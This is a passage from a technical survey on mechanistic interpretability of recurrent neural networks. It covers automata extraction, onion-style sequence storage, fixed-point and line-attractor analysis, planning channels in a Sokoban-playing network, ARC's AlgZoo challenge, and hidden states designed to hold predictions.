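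A discrete state makes a network's transitions easy to list and check, but it doesn't come with a name. In the automata of Wang and colleagues, each state is a numbered centroid, and a person has to notice that centroid 17, say, means "two 0s at the end". That is easy with four states and two symbols. For the film reviews, they named the centroids by listing the words most likely to lead to each one and by applying the network's classifier to the centroid itself. "Worst", "terrible" and "poorly" led to a centroid they call negative, and "loved" and "definitely" to one they call positive. The words for another centroid were "not", "or", "Italian" and "never", which suggest no name, and they report that only some of the centroids were meaningful. Moving the network to the "positive" centroid halfway through a review and checking how it classifies the review would test the names better than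 the word lists do.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

The extraction methods above detect clusters, and most probes detect directions. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that neither would detect. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The correct state is the list of symbols, and the researchers expected each position in the list to have its own set of directions in the hidden vector.

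To test this, they trained a rotation of the hidden space to find a separate set of directions for each position. They then replaced the values along one position's directions with values from a run on a different sequence. If the directions hold that position, the network should output the other sequence's symbol there and leave the rest unchanged. They also looked for directions that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the percentage of sequences that were exactly right.

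| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Directions for single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitudes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks repeated sequences almost perfectly, but both searches for directions failed on them. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the gates in a small network and found that they all closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

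In the GRU, each symbol has its own vector, which is the same at every position, and the state is roughly a sum of these vectors at shrinking scales. Decimal notation similarly combines 7, 2 and 5 into 7.25 by multiplying them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and adding the results. Subtracting the leading 7 leaves a number dominated by the next digit. The GRU outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, and removes it from the state. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

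The last row of the table reports a test of this account. The test changed the symbol at a given position by subtracting the old symbol's vector and adding the new one's, both at the scale for that position. With 64 hidden units, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, compared with 21% in a control that held two of the learned scaling parameters fixed. Ordinary probes, whether linear or small neural networks, could not decode the whole sequence from the state of these networks, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

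The previous section left open whether training would produce a code that hides one quantity in the small digits of another. These GRUs learned a code of that general kind, although peeling makes it easier to decode than the one in the rainfall example.

An intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it does not match the network's mechanism. In large networks with 1,024 units, changing magnitudes worked 94% of the time, even though the gates showed that the network stored each position in separate components. Csordás and colleagues suspect that their intervention could imitate this arrangement because it allows a different scale for each component.

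### Memory slots in a mixed-up basis

In a related experiment with a clearer result, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2023) trained an Elman network to read a series of binary vectors and then repeat it over and over with no further input. They predicted that the network would use a row of memory slots, which they call variable memories. At each step, every slot passes its contents to the slot before it, the last slot receives a new value computed from the others, and the network outputs whatever is in the last slot. For repetition, the new value is what the first slot held, so three slots holding P, Q and R become Q, R, P and then R, P, Q.

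The slots may not correspond to individual hidden units, so a plot of the raw state may look like noise. Karuvally and colleagues therefore compared eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches or rotates particular directions, because these do not depend on the choice of axes. Contents that circulate through eight slots return to their starting place after eight steps, so the predicted eigenvalues are rotations by multiples of an eighth of a turn. Across four tasks, whenever the comparison was possible, the angles in the trained networks differed from the predicted ones by about 0.01 radians or less on average.

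They then identified the slots in the trained network. The output weights show which directions the network reads from, and these directions define the last slot. Multiplying them repeatedly by the recurrent weights gives the other slots. They used the slots as new axes, as in the change of basis from the previous section, and plotted the state in them. The plot showed the stored vectors moving from slot to slot, and in the same axes the recurrent weights became a readable table of which slot copies to which.

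Karuvally and colleagues caution that the method treats the network as linear and that small numerical errors can spoil the new axes even when the eigenvalues match. One network also lacked the predicted structure, though it reached 97% accuracy. It had 64 hidden units, exactly the number of dimensions the repetition task needs. The small GRUs, whose state also had little spare room, lacked the expected layout too. The two experiments used different networks and different versions of the task, so the similarity is only suggestive.

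### Imitating a hidden Markov model without its states

The tasks so far are deterministic, whereas a hidden Markov model is a random process with a few states. At each step it may move to another state, and it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current one. Some researchers combine these models with LSTMs to get more readable states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) instead studied how an unconstrained recurrent network would imitate one. They trained networks with up to 200 hidden units, given only random noise as input, to produce sequences of symbols with the same statistics as the target model's.

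Torre and colleagues found that the network had a single fixed point, although one might expect a fixed point for each state of the target model, with noise occasionally moving the network from one to another. Without noise, the network settled at that point from any starting state they tried. With noise, it moved around a closed loop, slowly through regions where one symbol was most likely and quickly between them.

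In the network trained on a two-state model, they traced these crossings to particular units. Two groups of three "kick neurons" stay silent while the network is in a slow region. Larger populations, about 70 units in total, accumulate the noise and eventually push one of the groups above its threshold, which starts the crossing. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise that reached them through these populations trapped the network in its current region. Doubling either one made the network overshoot. The same manipulations on other units did not stop the switching.

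The networks also departed from the expected states on a family of target models with two to five states arranged in a row, whose symbol probabilities shifted gradually from one end to the other. Networks trained on the longer rows did not develop more slow regions. They produced the intermediate probabilities through the angle of the output weights relative to the loop. A clustering algorithm set to find five states would therefore return five, even though the network does not have five separate regions.

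These networks may not reproduce the hidden Markov models exactly. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5% at every step, however long the model has been in its current state. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which would make a switch more likely the longer the network stays in a state. Three of their four measures of success compare average frequencies or neighbouring symbols, which could match even if the times between switches did not.

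### From toy tasks to real text

Researchers can use a toy task to prove that training sometimes produces a particular code and to identify methods that miss it, but not to show how common the code is elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues point out that onion representations suit a sequence that the network reads back in order, and would not work as a general memory. They suspect that large language models face similar pressure to compress, but did not test any. The known state is also defined by the task, and the network may solve the task in some other way, as Torre and colleagues' networks did.

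Extracting automata has been harder for networks trained on natural language. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, say that exact query-based methods work well on formal languages but take too much computation for natural language tasks. They instead used clustering to extract an automaton from an LSTM that sorts news titles into seven topics. The titles contain about 20,000 different words, and they estimate that the typical word appears only about twice. The automaton had 40 clusters, so most entries in its transition table had no data.

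With the missing entries left empty, the automaton chose the same topic as the LSTM for only 26% of test titles. Filling these entries with equal probabilities raised agreement to 60%, and borrowing from similar clusters raised it to 80%. Two further adjustments raised it to 84%. On the simpler task of spotting toxic comments, the final automaton agreed with the LSTM 94% of the time.

Even the better automaton for news titles disagrees with the LSTM on about one title in six. Part of the reason may be that Wei and colleagues cluster the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden vectors. Each cluster has a clear meaning because it stands for a range of topic probabilities, but those probabilities are not a sufficient state. Two beginnings of a title can produce the same probabilities and still lead the network to respond differently to the words that follow.

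## Case studies of trained recurrent networks

Networks trained on real text or difficult puzzles have no known correct state to compare their hidden states with. Researchers have still interpreted parts of several such networks, first by studying individual units and later by describing how the whole state changes. How much they have understood depends on what counts as understanding. They can describe most of the plan inside a puzzle-playing network with over a million parameters, but nobody has derived the accuracy of one 432-parameter network from its weights.

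### Single units that track something

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another had a high value at the start of each line that fell towards the end, which would help the network predict the line break. A large share of the cells had no easy interpretation. Because this method only matches cell values to the text by eye, it can't show whether the network relied on these cells.

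In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One unit followed sentiment so closely that a threshold on its value classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing this unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text made the resulting reviews favourable or unfavourable.

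Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier trained without the sentiment unit did almost as well as one trained on all the units, and that 100 randomly chosen units gave better results than the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread across the hidden state, although this one unit represented it unusually clearly.

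In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) used ablation, setting a unit to zero and measuring what the network could no longer do. They studied subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy", using a language model with two layers of 650 units. Only two of the 1,300 units substantially damaged agreement across an intervening noun when removed, one for singular subjects and the other for plural subjects. Other units, which tracked the structure of the sentence, partly controlled when these two stored and released their information. When the verb came directly after the subject, no single unit mattered much, because many units carried the subject's number.

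These units are exceptions. A layer of 650 units cannot give each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary its own unit, and most units respond to many words with no obvious connection. A readable unit usually tracks something that the network needs for a long time and takes only a few values, such as whether a quotation is open. To interpret the rest of the state, researchers need methods that don't depend on individual units.

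### Fixed-point analysis

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated a trained network as a physical system that moves through the space of its states. Their method looks for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant, and describes the motion around them:

1. Hold the input at a constant value x, often zero, and define the speed of the update at a state h as q(h) = ½ |f(h, x) − h|². The speed is zero exactly at the fixed points.
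2. Start from many states that the network visited while doing its task. Adjust each state by gradient descent, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling. A state where q is tiny but not zero is a slow point, and it matters too because the network lingers there.
3. Near each such point, replace the update with a matrix J. The entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the new state per unit change in component j of the old one. A small deviation d from a fixed point then becomes approximately Jd after one step.
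4. Compute the eigenvalues of J. A deviation along the direction of an eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ at every step, so it fades if λ is between −1 and 1, grows if λ is larger than 1, and persists if λ is 1. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation.

The one-unit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) is a simple example. With zero input, its fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Here J reduces to the slope, 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at 0 and 0.17 at ±0.96. A small deviation from 0 doubles at each step, while one from either outer point shrinks to about a sixth of its size. The network therefore stores one bit by settling at one of the two outer points.

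The analysis also predicts which inputs will overwrite the bit. If the state is 0.96, an input of −1 lowers it to 0.72, and it then climbs back. An input of −3 takes it past the unstable point to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. Overwriting the bit from this state requires an input below about −1.9.

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a larger memory. Three inputs each delivered occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network had to report the sign of the latest pulse on each input. The signs can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and the trained network had a stable fixed point for each. Saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along one or a few, lay between these fixed points. The saddle points determined the route the network took from one memory to another after a pulse.

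### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

The best-known result from this method on real data comes from *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They found many points where the state hardly moves, arranged along an approximate line, rather than a few isolated fixed points.

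Along such a line, J has one eigenvalue close to 1, and the rest are smaller. Favourable and unfavourable words push the state in opposite directions along the line. These movements hardly fade, so the network adds up the evidence, and the output weights convert the final position into a verdict. Neutral words mostly push the state in directions that fade. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.995, 61% of a word's effect remains after 100 further words, compared with only 0.003% if it is 0.9.

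This explanation covers hundreds of units at once, and its main variable has a name, the running total of sentiment. It also held across types of network and several collections of reviews. But a running total ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network handles "not good". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words such as "not" briefly move the state into a region where the following words have a different effect.

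Across thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks, Huang and colleagues found differences between networks that performed equally well, so one network's fixed points may not match another's.

### Networks that are linear once the input is known

Fixed-point analysis approximates a nonlinear update near selected points. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the need for an approximation by changing the architecture. Their network has a separate matrix W and constant vector b for each possible input symbol, and applies no nonlinear function to the state:

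hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

This is a hard constraint on the form of the update, although it doesn't name any component. In return, one can calculate exactly how much each earlier input contributes to a prediction. If the state starts at zero and the network reads the letters c, a and t, substituting each state into the next equation gives

h₃ = W(t)W(a)b(c) + W(t)b(a) + b(t)

The three terms are the contributions of c, a and t, in that order. The output weights turn each term into an amount to add to the score of every possible next letter. A letter's contribution is transformed by the matrices of the letters after it, but doesn't depend on the letters before it. In an LSTM, the effect of the same letters would also depend on the network's state before it processed them.

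After "annual reve", for example, the next letter could be n, for "revenue", or r, for "reverse". The letters of "reve" alone favour r, but the contributions from "annual" together raise the score of n enough to change the prediction. Foerster and colleagues also found that a letter's contribution shrinks quickly over about the next ten letters and more slowly after that. They suggest that the fast decay reflects information within words and the slow decay reflects information across words.

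The test of the design used a network of 216 units and Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and a space. The table gives the error in bits per character. An error of 1.58 bits corresponds to giving the correct next character a probability of about one third.

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 parameters | 1.28 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
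| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Input-switched affine | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

The constraint does not reduce performance at the largest size and reduces it slightly at the smallest. Switching matrices is essential to this result, since a linear network with the same matrix for every letter reached only 3.1 bits.

On a harder collection of text with capitals and punctuation, the best LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters, and the best affine network reached 1.36 with 41 million. Foerster and colleagues tuned these runs by hand, so the comparison is rough. The affine network does worse partly because it needs a matrix for each symbol, which uses up parameters quickly. With pairs of letters as the symbols, it needs 729 matrices, and an LSTM of the same size did better, with 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55.

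Because the update is linear, Foerster and colleagues could also use the change of basis from the theory section to analyze a 35-unit network. The network reads two types of bracket and outputs how deeply each is nested, from 0 to 5, with a delay of one step. Its state looks like noise in the original axes, but in the new ones it consists of separate markers for the current and previous depth of each bracket type. The matrix for "[" moves the marker for square brackets up by one place, stopping at 5, and doesn't change the marker for round brackets. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions have any noticeable effect. The 216 dimensions of the text network have no comparable description, since the exact contributions explain individual predictions but don't show what the state stores.

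### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network that learns the game from rewards alone. Nobody programmed it to plan, but it solves more puzzles if it processes the opening position several times before it has to move.

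Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters. Its hidden state has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the 10 × 10 board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. The same weights apply at every square and mostly combine information from neighbouring squares. The architecture therefore ties every number to a square before training, which makes this state easier to read than a language model's, even though the channels have no names.

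The researchers trained linear probes to predict which way a box would next move off each square. The probes predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers made the smallest change to its hidden state that raised a probe's score for a different direction to a chosen level. The box moved in the new direction 49% of the time. Many attempts failed because the requested push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

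A similar probe for the player's movements was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the box probe. But changing the hidden state along the movement probe's direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser count. The player's route mostly follows from where the boxes have to go, so a probe can predict it from a plan for the boxes.

The probes also showed that the plan became longer and more accurate as the network got more time. Letting the network process the opening position six extra times raised the share of solved puzzles by 4.7%. Without this extra processing, the network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

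In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent the plan directly, so they no longer needed probes to read it. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will later move right. They labelled 59 channels as path channels, which hold future movements of boxes, the player or both. Another 16 hold the next action or the locations of objects, and 21 have no label.

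To test the labels, they erased the channels' memory of the previous step while letting the network recompute the channels from the current position. Erasing it in the path channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for all the other channels. Because there are more path channels than others, they also tried erasing only 37 random path channels, the same number as the others, and the drop was still 41.3%. They then changed the channels by hand to redirect the next move. The table compares the success rates of these changes with those of the earlier probes, in percent.

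| What the intervention changed | Through labelled channels | Through probes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Planned player movements | 53.2 | 20.7 |
| Both | 88.1 | not tested |
| Next action, as shared with all squares | 99.7 | not tested |

Labelling the channels made the weights between them readable too. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and the target is square 6. The input weights switch on the "right" channel at square 2 and at square 5, next to the target. At each update, one set of weights copies activity a square forwards, from 2 to 3, and another copies it a square backwards, from 5 to 4. The two segments meet, and the channel is now active at squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, meaning that the box should move right from each of them. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

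Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same weights that extend a path also pass these negative values back along it, which deletes its last few steps and lets an alternative grow. Where two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths, as predicted from this account, and enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. Four other networks, trained from different random starts, contained similar channels and weights.

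It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, the researchers defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They tentatively concluded that the network does not do this, because they found no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 study found competing path segments, but the choice between them depends on the strength of their activity, and it is debatable whether that amounts to an estimate of value. The 2025 study also leaves part of the network unexplained. Erasing the memory of the non-path channels, which include the 21 unlabelled ones, still does measurable harm.

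### AlgZoo and two standards of explanation

An explanation can support successful interventions and still not say how often the network will succeed. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, released AlgZoo in January 2026 to test explanations against this harder requirement. Its best-studied networks read a short sequence of random numbers and report the position of the second-largest. They have a single layer of ReLU units, no constants and a state that starts at zero:

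hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + w xₜ)

After the network reads the last number, a matrix of output weights turns the state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with 16 units that reads ten numbers has 256 weights in W, 16 in w and 160 in the output matrix, or 432 in all.

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. Running the network on many random inputs and counting the errors also gives an estimate, but doesn't explain the network. Guessing 10% accuracy for a network with ten possible answers counts as reasoning from its structure but is a very poor estimate, so ARC needs to judge quality as well, which it does in two ways.

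One standard compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. For the 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random sequences give an estimate with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, or well under a second on an ordinary computer. An explanation that takes a researcher months to find must still produce an estimate at least this accurate with no more computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this standard, that such a method always exists, given suitable advice about the network.

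The other standard, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. If an explanation relies on checking a fact that had one chance in 2,048 of being true, that fact adds 11 bits to the total, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total also includes whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. A long list of separately checked facts therefore fails this standard, even if every fact is correct.

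### The networks with 10 and 32 parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC discusses has two units and reads two numbers, p and then q. The second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with weights of 1 and −1. After the first number, its state is (ReLU(p), ReLU(−p)), and after the second it is

(ReLU(q − p), ReLU(p − q))

The score for position 1 is the first component minus the second, which equals q − p, and the score for position 2 is p − q. With p = 3 and q = 1, the state is (0, 2) and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs position 2.

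The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it makes about one error in 13,000. ARC explained this error rate by dividing the p–q plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, within each of which the network is linear because it uses ReLUs and has no constants. In each wedge, the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 equals αp − βq, with α and β positive. This difference should be positive exactly when p is larger than q. In four wedges, checking which of α and β is larger is enough. The other two contain the line p = q, where the answer changes, so α and β have to be almost equal there. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

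A mismatch of one part in 2,048 tilts the network's boundary away from the true one by 1/4,096 radian in each of the two wedges, so the gaps between the boundaries cover a total angle of 1/2,048 radian. Pairs of independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the chance of landing in a gap, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
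|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training needed to find these weights, so it regards the network as fully understood. The calculation also takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of sequences.

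Checking every wedge does not scale, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network has four units, three inputs and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC already had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for this network, and its estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain than it is for the smaller one.

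### The running-maximum circuit

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for units that form small circuits of their own. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Writing u for unit 2 and v for unit 4, and rounding the weights to whole numbers, their updates are

uₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁)

vₜ = ReLU(xₜ − uₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁)

Let mₜ be the largest of 0 and the first t inputs. The claim is that u + v always equals m. It is true at the start, when all three are 0. If it is true at step t − 1, then uₜ = ReLU(mₜ₋₁) = mₜ₋₁, because m is never negative. For the other unit, the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b gives

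vₜ = ReLU(xₜ − mₜ₋₁) = max(xₜ, mₜ₋₁) − mₜ₋₁ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁

The two sum to mₜ, so the claim also holds at step t, and by induction at every step. Unit 2 stores the previous maximum, and unit 4 stores how much the latest input raised it.

Units 6 and 7 build on this pair. Unit 7 computes ReLU(uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁ − xₜ), which by the same identity is mₜ − xₜ, the gap between the maximum and the latest input. Unit 6 computes ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − xₜ). Since uₜ₋₁ is the maximum from two steps earlier, this is a similar gap, but with the maximum taken over every input except xₜ₋₁.

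| Step | Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Their sum, the maximum so far | Unit 7 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At step 4, unit 7 shows that the maximum exceeds the latest input by 1. Unit 6 is 0 because the latest input would be the maximum without the 2 from step 3. Unit 1 combines the other four units to leave out the input from two steps before the latest.

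Maxima with one input left out are useful for this task because leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. (About 1% of sequences have fewer than two positive numbers, so the 0 in the definition of m replaces the second-largest value.) ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

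The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be a copy of that design. The circuit accounts for five units, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC also has no account of how the small rounding errors in these weights affect the later units. Several units have accurate names, and their updates follow from the weights, but this is not yet enough to derive the 95.3% figure. ARC has made deriving it a public challenge. To prevent a lucky guess from winning, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's squared error over many altered networks.

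### Partial solutions and later progress

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments below ARC's post. One modelled units 1, 6, 7 and 8 using only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the number of steps since the largest arrived. The fit explained 99.2% of the variance overall, but closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. It did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the output the task requires.

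In Martin Keane's account of how the network finds the position, the state follows a spiral as the steps pass, and the output weights convert the angle of the spiral into a position. The network also has to tell whether the largest or the second-largest number came first, which it does with a correction to the state about a quarter the size of the main spiral. Removing almost any unit lowered the accuracy sharply, so the 11 units outside ARC's circuit also contribute.

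A reply pointed out that Keane had observed these patterns in the network's activity and would still have to deduce them from the weights. He then took a step toward this. Once an analyst knows which ReLU units are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is a product of matrices. Keane reported that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a large input arrives, which gave him one combined matrix for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. With these matrices, an analyst can treat the network much like an input-switched affine one.

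Keane mostly analyzes sequences in which he set the other eight numbers to zero, and the network is always right on those. Its errors must therefore come from smaller numbers disturbing the state. The combined matrices alone don't account for that disturbance, so they aren't enough to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy.

No full solution appears to have been published by early October 2026, but ARC has made progress on an easier problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, estimates the average output of wide feedforward networks without running them, and does so more accurately than sampling. Those networks have random weights and no recurrence. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and has yet to cover trained networks. It has also opened a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to predict the average activity of each unit in a network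 from the network's weights. The organisers describe methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

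## Training networks whose state must be predictions or concepts

A network's hidden state is hard to read after training, partly because ordinary training doesn't reward a readable layout. Researchers have also tried deciding in advance what the state should contain. They have filled it with the network's own past outputs, predictions of future observations, and concepts that people have labelled.

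### A state made of past outputs

Jordan (1986), in *Serial Order*, wanted to explain how people produce sequences of actions, such as the sounds of a word. In his network, each output unit feeds a state unit, and each state unit also feeds back to itself with a weight μ:

sₙ = μsₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₁

Here x is the output and s is the state. Each component of the state is a fading total of one output. With μ = ½, outputs of 1, 0 and 1 give states of 1, 0.5 and 1.25. Jordan fixed these connections and trained only the part of the network that turns the state into the next output, so this is a hard constraint. He chose a fading total because a memory of only the last n outputs fails when the same n outputs appear twice in a sequence, followed by different outputs each time.

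A state with a known definition also makes training easier. *Jordan (1986)* (2002), a summary of the work, describes the state as fully observable. The trainer can compute the correct state at every step from the target sequence and feed it to the network. Jordan found that this technique, called teacher forcing, speeds up learning.

However, such a state records only what the network has already output. In the three-zeros task from the section on known states, suppose the network outputs "accept" or "reject" after each symbol. It should accept after each symbol of 11 and of 00, so both strings leave the same state. If the next symbol is 0, the network should accept 110 and reject 000, but it gives the same output for both because the state and input are the same. Elman's network avoids this by copying its hidden units instead of its outputs, as *Graded State Machines* describes, but the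 copied units have no names.

### A state made of predictions

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed defining the state as a set of predictions about what will happen next. Each prediction is the probability that a test succeeds, where a test is a series of actions and the observations that should follow them.

One of their examples has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would go past an end, and always shows 0. "Reset" moves it to the rightmost position, and shows 1 only if it was already there. Two predictions are enough to model this system:

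| Since the last reset | Chance that a reset now shows 1 | Chance that a reset shows 1 after one more float |
|---|---|---|
| No floats | 1 | 0.5 |
| One float | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two floats | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Three floats | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A memory of the last ten actions and observations cannot model it exactly, because after ten floats the memory contains only floats and 0s. The two predictions track how long ago the reset happened, and anyone can test them by carrying out the actions many times. Littman and colleagues also proved that a linear version of the idea never needs more predictions than the number of states in the smallest equivalent hidden-state model.

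Sutton and Tanner extended the idea in *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2004) by letting predictions refer to other predictions. Suppose an agent moves around a ring of six positions, and its sensor reads 1 at position 6 and 0 everywhere else. The first component predicts the sensor reading after one step to the right. The second predicts the first component's value after that step, which makes it a prediction two steps ahead, and so on up to the fifth component. At position 4, the correct values are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. After a step to the right, they become 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Every component gets a training target after a single step, even though the fifth predicts a reading five steps ahead.

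The original learning rule can diverge on this ring, meaning the predictions get worse instead of settling. Schlegel and colleagues found that the problem seemed to disappear when they traced errors back two steps instead of one. An unconstrained recurrent network of the same design also learned the task with two steps and outperformed the one whose state had to consist of predictions.

### General value function networks

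Schlegel and colleagues combined these ideas with ordinary recurrent networks. In the simplest version, the designer picks one component of the state and adds a term to the training loss. For the power-plant example in the theory section, the loss at step t is

Lₜ = (ŷₜ − yₜ)² + (sₜ,₁ − xₜ₊₁₀,₁)²

The first term is the error on the main task. In the second, sₜ,₁ is the first component of the state and xₜ₊₁₀,₁ is the water temperature ten steps later. If the network outputs 52 when the answer is 50, and the component is 81 when the later temperature is 78, the loss is 4 + 9 = 13. Many different states usually give similar accuracy on the main task, and the second term steers training towards those in which the first component predicts the water temperature.

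This version has two drawbacks. Training has to wait ten steps for each target, and predictions of a single distant reading can be very noisy. Schlegel and colleagues therefore use general value functions, which predict a discounted sum of future signals. Three choices define each one:

- The policy π is the way of acting that the prediction assumes.
- The cumulant c is the signal to add up.
- The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later signals count. It can depend on the situation, and a discount of 0 ends the sum.

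The value V of a history h is the expected sum, which satisfies

V(hₜ) = E[cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁V(hₜ₊₁)]

The main test environment, Compass World, is a grid surrounded by coloured walls. The agent sees only the colour directly in front of it, which is white anywhere away from the walls. The question "Am I facing the red wall?" becomes a value function with the policy "go forward", a cumulant of 1 on seeing red and 0 otherwise, and a discount of 1 that drops to 0 on seeing any colour. If the agent would see red on its third step forward, the value is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. With a discount of 0.9 before the wall, the value is 0.9² = 0.81, so it also indicates the distance to the wall.

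In a general value function network, every component of the state is a prediction of this kind. The training target for a component is the next cumulant plus the discount times the component's next value. If a component is 0.70, the next observation is white (a cumulant of 0) and the component then becomes 0.90, the target with a discount of 0.9 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The network can learn from this error of 0.11 without waiting for the agent to reach the wall.

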